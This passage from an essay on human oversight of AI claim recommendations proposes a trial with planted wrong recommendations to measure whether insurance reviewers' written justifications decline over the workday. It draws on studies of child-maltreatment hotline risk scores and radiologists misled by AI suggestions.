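People don't always choose the option that takes the least effort, though. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But the approval rule applied to particular recommendations, and the study didn't compare it with having no rule, so the rule may still have discouraged some justified overrides.

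### A trial that would measure the decline

An insurer with enough staff could replace most of these assumptions with data in a month. Suppose 160 claims reviewers take part for 20 working days. A computer assigns 40 to each of four groups, which get prompts on no claims, every claim, a random fifth of claims, or doubtful claims. The software shuffles the claims each day so hard ones don't cluster in the afternoon.

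Each reviewer's 60 daily claims would include three old ones, one in each third of the day, for which investigators have already established the correct outcome and the AI's recommendation is wrong. The main result would be how many of these wrong recommendations reviewers accept, because a reviewer can write a good reason without checking the claim, or a poor one after checking it carefully. The software would have to stop the old claims from triggering real payments or refusals.

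Medical researchers have used planted errors before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers dropped from 80% to 20%. A 30% error rate would be a poor model for claims work because people would soon notice it. Three planted errors in 60 claims add only 5 percentage points to the real error rate.

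Each group would encounter 800 planted errors in each third of the day, enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points between morning and late afternoon if we treat the errors as independent. Comparisons between groups would be less precise because reviewers differ and each group has only 40 reviewers.

Comparing the groups at the same hour would help separate tiredness from the effect of the prompts. By four o'clock, someone prompted on every claim might have typed 50 reasons and someone prompted on a random fifth of claims only 10, after equally long workdays. If only the first person has stopped giving substantive reasons, the length of the day can't be the cause. The group prompted at random would also show whether unpredictable prompts make people more careful on the claims that don't get one.

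The researchers could separate habituation from learned shortcuts by changing the prompt on randomly chosen days in the third and fourth weeks. On some of those days it would look different but ask the same question, and on others it would ask a new one. If the reasons improved when only the prompt's appearance changed, that would suggest habituation. If they improved only with a new question, stock phrases would be the more likely cause. The researchers could also use the first claims on Monday mornings to measure how much the reasons improve after a weekend's rest.

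Unlike the physicians who rated the Chicago clinicians' justifications, the people who score the reasons should see the claim file, but not the time, the date or the reviewer's group. A further test would give scorers one reason and two similar claim files and ask which claim the reason was written for. They would be right about half the time if the reason was "per policy" and nearly always if it mentioned the corroded pipe.

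A chatbot's reasons would pass that test too, so the software would need to record when people paste text into the box, with their knowledge, as Xu and Malkin did in their survey. This would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer, but retyping is slow, and most people who ask a chatbot for a reason are presumably trying to save time.
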